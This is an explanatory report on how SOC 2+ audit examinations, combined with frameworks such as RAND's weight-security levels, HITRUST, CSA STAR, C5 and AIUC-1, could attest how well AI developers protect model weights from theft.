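# SOC 2+ examinations as a way to attest the security of AI model weights

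## What SOC 2, SOC 2+ and model-weight security are

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls over its systems, under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants. A control is a specific measure the company operates, such as requiring two people to approve any access to a sensitive file store. Businesses ask their software suppliers for SOC 2 reports because they cannot inspect the suppliers' data centres themselves.

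Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, already hold SOC 2 reports for the products they sell. Unlike ordinary software suppliers, they also own model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A SOC 2+ examination, which adds requirements from another framework to an ordinary SOC 2 examination, is one way an accounting firm could test how well a developer protects the weights.

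### Who does what in the examination

Management first writes a description of the system, chooses the criteria, states the controls that should meet them, and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls work. The accounting firm, acting as service auditor, then tests the controls and gives its own opinion on the same points. In the Type 2 report on OneTrust, a seller of compliance software, the auditor's letter makes OneTrust's management responsible for choosing the criteria and identifying the risks, and the auditor responsible only for the opinion. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) likewise advises companies to list the services to be evaluated, then choose criteria that suit what they have promised clients.

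The auditor's opinion has a narrow scope. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Department of Labor's website, the auditor uses the trust services criteria to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". Service commitments are the promises a company makes to its customers, and system requirements are what the system has to do for the company to keep them. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, short of certainty. If the company met the criteria except for some stated failures, the auditor issues a qualified opinion. An opinion with no such exceptions is commonly called a clean opinion.

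A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and it includes the auditor's tests and their results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has posted a Type 1 report on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers only the platform on which METR runs its evaluations and only one category, security, as of 1 August 2025. It contains the auditor's report, management's assertion and management's description of the platform, in that order. According to the report, the controls were suitably designed on that date. A Type 2 report would be needed to show whether METR's staff followed them through the autumn.

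The trust services criteria are the AICPA's own yardstick for SOC 2, and they fall into five categories:

- Security: the company protects its information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage.
- Availability: the systems are up and usable when the company has said they will be.
- Processing integrity: processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.
- Confidentiality: the company protects the information it has designated as confidential.
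- Privacy: the company handles personal information properly, from collection to disposal.

The security criteria, which the AICPA calls the common criteria, also apply to the other four categories. An auditor can apply the criteria to a whole company or only to part of it, such as a subsidiary or division, according to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023). Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that the 2022 revision kept the criteria and changed only the points of focus, the explanatory notes under each criterion. The AICPA proposed changes to its attestation standards in 2026, but these would not change the criteria either, according to a vendor's summary, Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

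The Department of Labor's table lists the permitted users of a SOC 2 report as the company itself and any customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators who know enough about the system to understand the report. The AICPA also has a separate examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, whose report is suitable for the general public. It normally covers a company's whole cybersecurity programme, while SOC 2 covers a system that provides a service.

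A SOC 2+ examination is a SOC 2 examination whose report also covers criteria or subject matter beyond the trust services criteria. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide provides for this under a heading on additional subject matters and additional criteria, which appears in the contents list at the bookseller World of Books.

### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

The standard account of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND. One of RAND's two reasons for focusing on weights over the other parts of an AI system is that they are the end product of a training run's data, computing power and algorithmic refinements. RAND cites reported training costs for two 2023 models, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing the weights has to pay for all of that again. A thief needs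 only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The other reason to focus on weights is that they are easier to defend than the alternatives, such as a model's architecture. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not a file of several terabytes, and defenders have a chance to notice a transfer of that size. Most people who work with a model never need to read the raw weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying. However, a commercial model has to be online all day to serve customers, so its owner cannot keep the weights offline.

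A developer that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off accounts. A thief with a copy of the weights can drop these safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It points to Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. If future models could give real help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, the public, as well as the developer, would have a stake in keeping the weights secure.

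RAND's scale for model-weight security has five levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the strength of attacker that a system should be likely to stop, and recommends security measures for each. It sorts attackers into five corresponding categories, described by rough limits on their people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example | Rough ceiling on the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
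| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A lone professional hacker | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A state-sponsored hacking group at its ordinary work | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
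| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading intelligence service that has made this model a priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the bottom of RAND's scale to the top. RAND describes its attacker categories as thresholds along a continuum, and it set them in consultation with outside experts. Its 32 interviews with government security specialists, industry experts, AI company staff and others produced some significant disagreements. The scale is useful to an auditor because it fixes a strength of attack in advance, which the trust services criteria do not do.

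### What a clean SOC 2 report can leave out

The trust services criteria do not mention AI models or their weights. They are deliberately general because businesses as different as payroll processors and cloud providers have to use the same text. The closest fit in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) is criterion CC6.1, which covers controlling access to "protected information assets". Weights fit that phrase, and a developer that designated them as confidential would also bring them under the confidentiality category. A developer could therefore include weight protection in an ordinary SOC 2 report, but the criteria do not require it.

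Suppose a developer sells access to its model over the internet and promises in its contracts to keep customers' prompts confidential. Management describes the production system that serves those customers. The service auditor checks a sample of that system's access approvals, encryption settings and incident records, finds them in order, and gives a clean opinion. The weights sit on the same servers, so the same controls give them some protection. But the researchers keep another copy on a training cluster that the description leaves out, and the theft of that copy may not break any promise the developer made to a customer. The auditor's opinion would still be correct, because under the rules of the examination management draws the boundary of the system and the auditor measures the controls against commitments the company chose to make.

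Even if the description covered every copy, a second difficulty would remain because the criteria don't specify what kind of attacker the controls must stop. One company's controls might stop only a hobbyist while another's could withstand a foreign intelligence service, and both companies could satisfy the access criterion if each had matched its controls to the risks it had identified. This is acceptable for a customer worried about leaked invoices, but someone who wants to know whether a state could steal the weights learns almost nothing from a clean report.

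### What developers hold today

OpenAI offers customers a Type 2 report through its *Trust Portal* for the period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. Both cover security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists the products in scope, which include ChatGPT Enterprise, the ChatGPT versions for education, healthcare and teachers, the API Platform that developers use to build on OpenAI's models, and the coding assistant Codex. OpenAI sells all of these, and the list has no entry for research or training systems.

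Anthropic's public help page lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, but does not give the period or categories covered. TX-RAMP is a Texas state programme that certifies cloud services for public bodies. Its *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise within Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production" environment, where "production" means the systems that serve customers.

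Google's reporting is the most regular of the three. According to Google Cloud's *SOC 2*, the company issues its core Type II reports every quarter, each covering the preceding twelve months, with Ernst & Young and Coalfire as auditors. Between reports, management writes "bridge letters" about material changes, but these letters carry no auditor's opinion. Google describes the reports as covering controls that protect customer data. The scope table from Google Cloud (2026), last modified on 16 July, lists well over a hundred services, all offered to customers. They include the Gemini app and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, on which businesses build with Google's models. The table has no row for Gemini's weights.

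Some of these reports may contain controls that protect weights. For example, a report on a system that serves a model may well cover access to the servers where the weights are stored. The full reports go to customers, and outsiders cannot tell from the public scope statements whether such controls are included. The statements also do not mention copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

The companies make their promises about weights in a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the protections it will add once a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks available that December and found commitments on weight security in all except that of Naver, a South Korean company. Developers usually commit to securing their weights against more sophisticated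 thieves when a model approaches a capability threshold.

Few of these promises correspond neatly to a RAND level. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" while it develops a model that crosses its High threshold, but does not specify which attackers the controls should stop. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, comes closer. It recommends security broadly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and with SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. These policies change quickly, so anyone who audits against one must first specify which version they are using. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with a rewritten version 3.0 in February 2026.

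No frontier developer is known to have published a SOC 2+ report that covers weight security. OpenAI's compliance page lists ordinary SOC 2 Type 2, two ISO standards and the government programmes TX-RAMP and FedRAMP. Its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), is a Level 1 self-assessment, a yes-or-no questionnaire that OpenAI completed itself. Anthropic's and Google's public compliance lists contain no SOC 2+ report either. One could exist privately, since the AICPA restricts who may use these reports. That seems unlikely, because companies advertise that they hold a SOC 2 report even when they share the text only with customers, and a developer with an auditor's opinion on its weight security would have good reason to mention it.

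## How other frameworks are added to a SOC 2 examination

Accounting firms have added outside frameworks to SOC 2 examinations for more than a decade, including health-data law, catalogues of cloud-security requirements and US government standards. They usually do this because customers want to know something that the trust services criteria do not cover. A developer that wanted an opinion on its weight security would use the same procedure with different criteria.

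### Added criteria and added subject matter

According to AICPA's *SOC 2® + Additional Subject Matter*, a company can ask for a SOC 2 examination to include additional criteria, additional subject matter, or both. If it adds criteria, the auditor evaluates the system's controls against requirements from another source as well as the trust services criteria. If it adds subject matter, the auditor also examines something that an ordinary SOC 2 examination does not cover, using separate criteria.

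A payroll company with hospitals among its clients might add the security requirements of HIPAA, the US health-data law. The auditor still examines the company's access controls and backups, but also checks them against HIPAA. A data-centre operator might want the auditor to confirm a description of its buildings, including their floor area, or its past record of keeping servers running. Floor area isn't a control, so the auditor checks whether the description is complete and accurate. The AICPA's examples of added subject matter also include a company's compliance with its own privacy statement.

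Accountants use these terms loosely. Schellman, a US accounting firm that specializes in security audits, calls everything added from outside SOC 2 "additional criteria" in its guide *Why Add Additional SOC 2 Criteria?* (2022), although it notes that the technical term is "additional subject matter".

Most of what a developer would want to add about weights concerns controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every copy, and so can be covered by added criteria. But some useful facts about weights are not controls, such as a list of every copy and its location, the maximum speed at which data can leave the building, and the outcome of a test in which hired attackers tried to steal the files. A developer could present these as added subject matter, and the auditor could report on whether the list was complete and the measurements accurate.

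The AICPA describes added subject matter as related to the company's services. The weights behind a commercial product clearly meet that description, and a copy of them on a training cluster arguably does too. But the weights of an unreleased model kept for research are not used to serve customers, so they are harder to fit into a SOC 2 examination. A developer could describe a system whose purpose is to store weights, but it would then have to explain what service that system provides and to whom.

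### What changes in the report

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a nonprofit that publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security requirements for cloud services. With input from the AICPA, it wrote a model report to show auditors how to add the matrix to a SOC 2 examination. The January 2023 version, CSA's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), covers security and availability. Springs Hosting's *Type 2 SOC 2 with HIPAA/HITECH* (2025) is a real report on a Colorado data-centre company, covering the year to 30 June 2025. The auditor added requirements from two US health-data laws, HIPAA and HITECH.

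Adding a framework first changes management's assertion. Springs Hosting's managers assessed their controls against both the trust services criteria and the health-law requirements, and the company was responsible for selecting both. The assertion refers only to "essential elements" of the two laws, so readers have to check the test tables to see which requirements the examination covered. If an AI developer's assertion referred only to "essential elements" of RAND's SL3, its readers would have to do the same.

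The system description then includes a section on the added requirements. In Springs Hosting's report, this section explains the company's policies, staff training, periodic testing and incident response under the health laws. It has one heading for requirements that do not apply to the system and another for controls that customers have to run themselves, which the auditor did not evaluate. In a report on weights, the list of requirements that do not apply would deserve close reading, because a developer could use it to leave out an inconvenient requirement. According to *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), by the accounting firm Moss Adams, the AICPA's updated SOC 2 guide added guidance on what a SOC 2+ report should disclose.

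The next part is the mapping, a table that matches the added requirements to the trust services criteria. Suppose a developer adds a requirement that two people approve every export of weights from storage. The mapping would list it beside CC6.1, the criterion on access to protected information. The same row, or one nearby, would include the company's control, such as a tool that blocks the release of a file without two approvals. It would also include the auditor's test and the result. For example, the auditor might inspect 40 export records from the period and find that one lacked a second approval.

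Auditors arrange this material in at least two ways. A SOC 2 + HITRUST report adds a health-sector security framework, and its last section shows how the HITRUST controls fit into the trust services criteria, according to *SOC 2 + HITRUST vs. HITRUST Certified CSF reports* by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. Springs Hosting's auditor instead put the security criteria first and then gave the health-law requirements their own tables, under headings such as physical safeguards and breach notification. The separate layout would suit weights better because some requirements, such as a cap on the rate at which data can leave a cluster, have no close counterpart in the trust services criteria.

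Most of the pages added to the report describe tests. Springs Hosting's report has about 115 pages of tests for the security criteria and about 95 more for the health laws. The auditor can often use one piece of evidence for both, but checks the added requirements just as thoroughly. Schellman tells clients that it tests added criteria the same way as the standard ones, over the same period or on the same date.

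Last comes the auditor's opinion, where wording matters most. In the CSA's model the auditor reports on three matters, which Cloud Security Alliance (2022) set out when it released the first version:

- whether management's description of the system follows the AICPA's rules for such descriptions;
- whether the controls were well designed and worked, judged by the trust services criteria for security and availability;
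- whether the company implemented the controls to meet the specifications in the Cloud Controls Matrix.

An auditor who confirms only that the matrix's controls were implemented, meaning put in place, makes a weaker claim about the matrix than about the trust services criteria, where the opinion also covers whether the controls worked. A control against weight theft that was documented and built into software could count as implemented even if engineers routinely bypassed it. Schellman describes a stronger practice for the same matrix, with tests of whether the controls worked over the whole period. Readers of a SOC 2+ report should therefore check whether the auditor's opinion on the added criteria covers only implementation or also whether the controls worked.

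Springs Hosting's auditor used the stronger wording throughout. According to the opinion, the controls "operated effectively" over the year, based on the trust services criteria and the health-law requirements. The report also has a section for management's responses to testing exceptions, which are cases where a test found that a control had not worked as stated. The opinion is still clean, because auditors qualify an opinion only for material failures, meaning those serious enough to affect the conclusion. The opinion does not cover management's responses.

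Adding a framework also narrows the readership slightly. The auditor restricted Springs Hosting's report to readers who understand the health-law requirements as well as the trust services criteria. A report on weight security would presumably need readers who understand the attackers described in RAND's security levels.

### Whether the added opinion can fail on its own

A developer could easily meet the trust services criteria and fail a demanding standard for weight security. The AICPA's guidance suggests that an auditor could then qualify the opinion on that standard and leave the opinion on the trust services criteria clean, though it supports this more firmly for added subject matter than for added criteria.

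In an ordinary Type 2 examination, the subject matters are the description of the system, the design of the controls and their operation. The auditor gives an opinion on each, a step the AICPA's SOC 2 guide covers under "Expressing an Opinion on Each of the Subject Matters in the SOC 2 Examination" (contents list, World of Books). A company can therefore have a fair description and well-designed controls that did not work. Added subject matter has its own criteria and its own conclusion (AICPA & CIMA, *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement*, 2019). If a developer's inventory of weights were added and turned out to be incomplete, the auditor could say so without qualifying the opinion on the controls.

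The effect of failing an added criterion depends on how the auditor drafts the opinion. Springs Hosting's auditor covered the trust services criteria and the health laws in the same sentences. Had the company failed only a health-law requirement, the auditor would have had to qualify the joint sentence and explain which criteria the failure concerned. The CSA's model gives the matrix its own item, so an auditor using it could qualify that item alone, and readers would immediately see which criteria the failure concerned. The heading in the guide does not settle whether the AICPA expects auditors to separate added criteria this way. A developer would benefit from agreeing on separate opinions with its auditor before the work begins.

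Even with separate opinions, one failure could affect both, because the same control often supports both sets of criteria. If engineers copied weights without the required approvals, that would breach the added requirement and could also be an access control failure under CC6.1. The auditor would have to decide whether the lapse was material to each opinion. The standard opinion would most plausibly remain unqualified when the developer's controls worked as designed but the added standard required stronger ones.

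### Five pairings in use

The five pairings below differ most in who publishes the added criteria. HITRUST is a private US organization whose framework serves mainly health care. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes SP 800-53, the government's general catalogue of security controls. The CSA runs a scheme called STAR based on its matrix. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote the C5 catalogue for cloud services. The newest pairing adds AIUC-1, a standard from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

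| Added to SOC 2 | Who wrote the criteria | Who may audit | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST framework | HITRUST, which drew on health law and other standards | An accounting firm for the opinion; a HITRUST-authorized assessor for the certificate | An opinion on both sets of criteria; HITRUST's certificate only after a separate process | The mapping leaves out privacy and processing integrity, and new versions make it out of date |
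| NIST SP 800-53 | A US government agency | An accounting firm | An opinion on the controls for a low, moderate or high security level | The company chooses the level, and no government approval follows |
| Cloud Controls Matrix (STAR Attestation) | The CSA, a nonprofit | An accounting firm that meets the CSA's competence rules | An opinion and an entry in a public registry | Long reports, and in the CSA's model a weaker opinion on the matrix |
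| C5 | A German government agency | An accounting firm, under international attestation standards | An opinion with the exceptions listed | A company can hold a report that contains serious exceptions |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside security specialists | A firm that AIUC has accredited, alongside AIUC's own tests | Assurance on AI agents, joined to SOC 2 | AIUC writes the standard, tests, certifies and insures |

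### HITRUST, and why an opinion is not a certificate

HITRUST's Common Security Framework draws on health law, payment-card rules, NIST standards and other sources. According to Schellman (2015), a joint working group of the AICPA and HITRUST wrote a model SOC 2 report and a mapping between the trust services criteria and version 7 of the framework. HITRUST decided which of its controls applied to each criterion. Schellman explains in a later guide that the mapping covers only the security, availability and confidentiality categories. The firm reports that its current combined audit includes 150 HITRUST requirements in the mapping.

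Companies buy these reports. Zoom, for example, offers customers a SOC 2 + HITRUST report on the security and availability of its communications platform, including its meetings and phone services.

The pairing needs regular upkeep, though. By November 2024 HITRUST had reached version 11 and was closing certification under some older versions the following spring, according to Baker Tilly's *What is HITRUST®?*. Each revision can break a mapping by adding requirements, removing them or changing their meaning. RAND published its levels in 2024 and has not promised to revise them on any schedule, so someone else would have to keep a mapping for weights current.

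A clean SOC 2 + HITRUST opinion does not make a company HITRUST certified. Baker Tilly explains that only HITRUST issues the certificate. The assessor collects the evidence for it under standards other than the AICPA's attestation standards. An accounting firm that signs a SOC 2+ opinion follows the AICPA's rules and reaches its own conclusion, and HITRUST has not reviewed or endorsed that work.

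Schneider Downs lists a combined option in which the client gets the SOC 2 + HITRUST report and, separately, HITRUST's certification report. Schellman, which sells this kind of service and so has an interest in promoting it, advertises that clients save time when one auditor gathers the evidence for two sets of criteria at once. The saving may be smaller with two different firms. HITRUST warns assessors that they are typically not among the intended users of someone else's SOC report, because SOC reports have a limited distribution, so an assessor has to get permission to rely on it while planning the work.

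A certificate is a short public statement that a company passed. An opinion comes with the system's boundaries, the tests and the exceptions, but mostly for readers with a business reason to see them. Only an opinion would be possible today for RAND's security levels, since RAND does not run a certification scheme. A developer with a clean SOC 2+ report against SL3 could truthfully say that an accounting firm had examined its controls against those criteria, but not that it was "SL3 certified".

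### The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR scheme

The CSA is the closest precedent for what an organization would have to do for weights, because it wrote a catalogue and then persuaded accountants to audit against it. It endorsed SOC 2 in a 2013 position paper after considering alternatives. One reason, according to the Journal of Accountancy, was that auditors could immediately adopt the matrix as added criteria, and the CSA could update it as technology changed. The CSA and the AICPA released the first guidelines for accountants in July 2014 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2014).

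The result is STAR Attestation, which is at Level 2 of the CSA's registry, one level above OpenAI's self-assessment. Outside assessors carry out Level 2 assessments. The CSA reserves "attestation" for the SOC 2 route and "certification" for the route through ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also restricts what a company can leave out. An auditor it interviewed said that a STAR Attestation had to include all 16 domains, or subject areas, then in the matrix, which made the report much longer. By 2022 the matrix had grown to 17 domains and 197 control objectives. Under this rule, a company cannot pick only the parts of the matrix that it finds easy, as Springs Hosting's "essential elements" would allow. Whoever wrote criteria for weights could set a similar rule, but the examination would be longer and more expensive.

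Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR Attestation v4* (2023) sets the competence requirements accountants must meet to perform a STAR attestation, defines its scope and explains how to submit the material to the CSA. On 5 March 2026, the CSA replaced it with *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program*, listed in *CSA Research Publications*. As the new title shows, accountants can now use the same scheme for AI systems. The CSA's separate catalogue for these systems, the AI Controls Matrix, includes a domain on model security.

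A developer could therefore commission a SOC 2+ report on an AI-specific control catalogue without waiting for new criteria. The report would need to state which edition the auditor used, because the CSA released version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix on 22 June 2026, more than three months after the guidelines.

Anyone can download the STAR attestation for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from the public registry, but the details of how Azure covers the matrix are in its SOC 2 Type 2 report, on Microsoft's own portal, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*. The attestation covers exactly the services that the SOC 2 report covers. If a developer left its training cluster out of the SOC 2 system, a STAR Attestation on the same basis would leave it out too.

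The attestation is also valid for six months or one year, depending on the type of report, according to the assessor A-LIGN's *CSA STAR Certification*. Schellman expects clients to renew annually, which fits the usual cycle of a Type 2 report.

### Two catalogues written by governments

NIST SP 800-53 is the simplest of the five to add, since any organization can use the catalogue for free. Schellman recommends adding it for companies that want to sell to US federal agencies or their contractors. The company states whether the data on its system needs low, moderate or high protection, which gives the reader some context for the controls.

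A SOC 2+ report can make a federal agency's review of a system easier, but it does not replace the agency's own approval procedures. NIST's levels also describe how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's describe the strength of attacker a system can withstand. A system that holds data at NIST's high level could still be breached by a leading intelligence service. NIST's catalogue could supply individual controls for weights, but an auditor could not infer a RAND level from a NIST one.

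Germany's BSI, a government agency, published the C5 catalogue of criteria for cloud providers in 2016 and revised it in 2020. Accounting firms do all the examinations under ISAE 3000, the international counterpart of the AICPA's attestation standards, and can combine them with a SOC 2 examination. The firms issue Type 1 and Type 2 reports, as they do for SOC 2, and the BSI does not issue a certificate.

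Under C5, providers also disclose facts other than their controls, such as the legal jurisdiction they operate under, where they process data and how they handle requests from investigators. These disclosures resemble the AICPA's added subject matter. A weights standard could include similar ones, such as which governments could compel staff with access to a model's weights to hand them over.

Since July 2024, German law has generally required cloud providers that process German health data to have a C5 report, and since July 2025 a Type 2 report. But a C5 report, like any attestation report, can contain exceptions or a qualified opinion, so a customer learns little from its existence without reading it. Interpreting a report on the security of model weights would be harder, because few readers outside the largest developers and some government agencies could judge whether an exception mattered.

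### The AICPA's offering with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA joined with AIUC on an "assurance certification" for business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (theprofessions.cloud, 2026) summarizes it for accountants as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

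The term "assurance certification" blurs a distinction that is clear in the HITRUST pairing, between an accounting firm's opinion on added criteria and a separate certificate. If the accounting firm adopts AIUC-1's requirements as added criteria, it gives an opinion on them and is responsible for that opinion under the AICPA's rules. If AIUC's certificate merely accompanies a SOC 2 report, the firm's opinion covers only the trust services criteria, and the reader relies on AIUC for assurance about AIUC-1. A buyer should ask which arrangement the offering provides.

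AIUC-1 covers six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. According to Schellman (2026), which became the first authorized auditor in February, AIUC runs thousands of hostile test scenarios against an agent and issues the certificate, while the accounting firm collects evidence and writes the detailed report. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. These tests of the product's behaviour go further than an ordinary SOC 2 examination, where the auditor mainly tests whether the company followed its own controls. Criteria for weights would probably need similar tests, since an auditor cannot tell from a record of approvals whether a skilled attacker could get around the approval process.

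AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance on AI agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats this combination of roles as a reason for caution about the certificate's worth. The article also argues that any new certification starts as a claim and has to earn trust through repeated scrutiny. When AIUC launched in 2025 with $15 million from investors, its stated goal was to build insurance, audit and certification together (Fortune, 2025).

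AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because an insurer that certifies a careless agent may have to pay when the agent causes a loss, while an ordinary certifier can collect its fee without that risk. The company has also brought in outside firms for part of the work. When Schellman signed on, co-founder Rajiv Dattani said its audit expertise complemented AIUC's technical evaluations.

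The insurance argument has some force for ordinary business losses if AIUC or the insurers behind it bear a large enough share of them. It would be much weaker for stolen weights, because the harm could fall mostly on people who hold no policy and could exceed any sum an insurer had agreed to pay.

Outside auditors help, but AIUC decides which firms qualify. Sensiba, a US accounting firm, received provisional accreditation and then audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, while AIUC watched (Sensiba, 2026). After the audit, AIUC granted full accreditation, and in November Sensiba described itself as one of only a few accredited firms. An auditor whose accreditation depends on AIUC may hesitate to criticize AIUC's standard or its test results.

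Like AIUC, HITRUST and the CSA hold more than one role. HITRUST writes its framework, authorizes assessors, issues certificates and owns the software that companies use for the process. The CSA helped develop AIUC-1 and added the certificate to its own STAR Registry in June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). But neither tests a product that it then certifies and insures. Of the five, the BSI separates these roles most clearly, because it writes criteria and leaves the examination and the opinion to others.

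AIUC-1 certificates are also narrow in scope. Each covers an individual agent or agent system, so a company with ten agents may hold a certificate for only one. KPMG's certificate, the first for a Big Four accounting firm, covers an internal agent called aIQ Capture that interviews staff about their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigor but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". A frontier developer's certificate for a customer-service agent could leave out copies of the weights on research servers, just as the developer's SOC 2 report could.

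## Whether RAND's security levels can serve as audit criteria

In each of the five pairings, another organization had already written requirements that an accounting firm could test. RAND's levels are the obvious starting point for model weights because they specify the attacker, but RAND wrote them to help security teams plan. As written, they do not meet the standard that auditors must apply to criteria. Many of the measures RAND lists under each level would meet it, although some need rewriting first.

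### What makes criteria suitable

An audit evaluates something against criteria, and without defined criteria the auditor's procedures can lose focus, as Colby explains in *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* (2020). The AICPA's rules on criteria are in its attestation standards, whose sections are labeled AT-C. Section 105 covers every attestation engagement, and section 205 covers examinations in which management makes an assertion, such as SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) states that a service auditor has to follow both. Its *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016) states that the two sections apply to reports dated from 1 May 2017 and that the AICPA based them on ISAE 3000, the international standard behind Germany's C5 examinations.

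Under section 105, criteria have to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete, and the report's readers have to be able to see them.

Relevant criteria bear on what is being examined and help readers make decisions about it. One of RAND's SL2 measures is to shred printed work documents. This is sensible because a printout might contain a password, but weights that take up several terabytes are too large to steal on paper. A rule about which servers may hold the weights is far more relevant to their theft.

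Objective criteria are free from bias, but a developer that writes its own criteria could set them to match its existing practice. If 300 people at the developer can copy its weights, it could write a criterion that limits copying rights to 300 people and pass without changing anything. RAND suggests a limit of 20 at SL3.

Criteria are measurable if different auditors, looking at the same evidence, would reach about the same conclusion. The Journal of Accountancy once gave the example of a resort town that wants to advertise its 300 days of sunny weather. An accountant could check that claim only after someone had decided how much sun makes a day sunny. RAND's SL3 measures include a test by outside attackers with "substantial funding", and an auditor could check that only after someone had decided how much funding is substantial. Another SL3 measure, which gives the company seven days to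 install critical security updates on production systems, does not have this problem.

Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably change a reader's decision. Criteria that covered only the servers used by customers would be incomplete for a reader who wanted to know whether anyone could steal the model. RAND considers five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations that another organization runs. It warns that a thief can take a less secure extra copy even if the rest of the system is well defended.

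Criteria also have to be available. A developer can publish them, or the report can reproduce them in full. Anyone can download RAND's report, but its copyright notice requires permission for commercial reuse, so an accounting firm would probably need RAND's permission to reprint the measures.

If only some parties can see the criteria, the auditor has to restrict the report to those parties. For instance, if a developer shared its confidential criteria with two customers and a regulator, only those three could use the report. The customers would lose little, because the AICPA already restricts SOC 2 reports. But if the developer cited the result in a public safety framework, most readers would know only that it had met a standard they could not read.

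A developer can avoid most of this by keeping criteria separate from controls. It could publish a criterion that limits the data leaving the storage system each year to a stated share of the weights' size, and describe the equipment that enforces the limit in the restricted part of the report.

### What the AICPA's 2026 proposals would change

In February and March 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued drafts that would revise both sections. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), the main changes to examinations concern evidence and risk assessment. These would change the auditor's work in ways that matter for weights, but they do not concern the test for suitable criteria, so weight-security criteria drafted now should not need rewriting because of them.

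The drafts would require auditors to evaluate information more carefully before using it as evidence, much as they do in an audit of financial statements. A log of copies of the weights, for example, is useful only if it is complete, and the auditor would need evidence that it was. The drafts also add requirements for relying on a specialist hired by management, such as a security firm that the developer had paid to try to steal its weights. Another new requirement covers information that someone else has already reported on, such as the information in a cloud provider's own SOC 2 report.

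The auditor would also assess risk in more detail, including the risk of fraud. When the examination covers whether controls work, the auditor would start from each control's objective. For example, if two people must approve every copy of the weights, the objective is that no unapproved copy exists, so the auditor would consider how staff might forge an approval or copy the weights without one.

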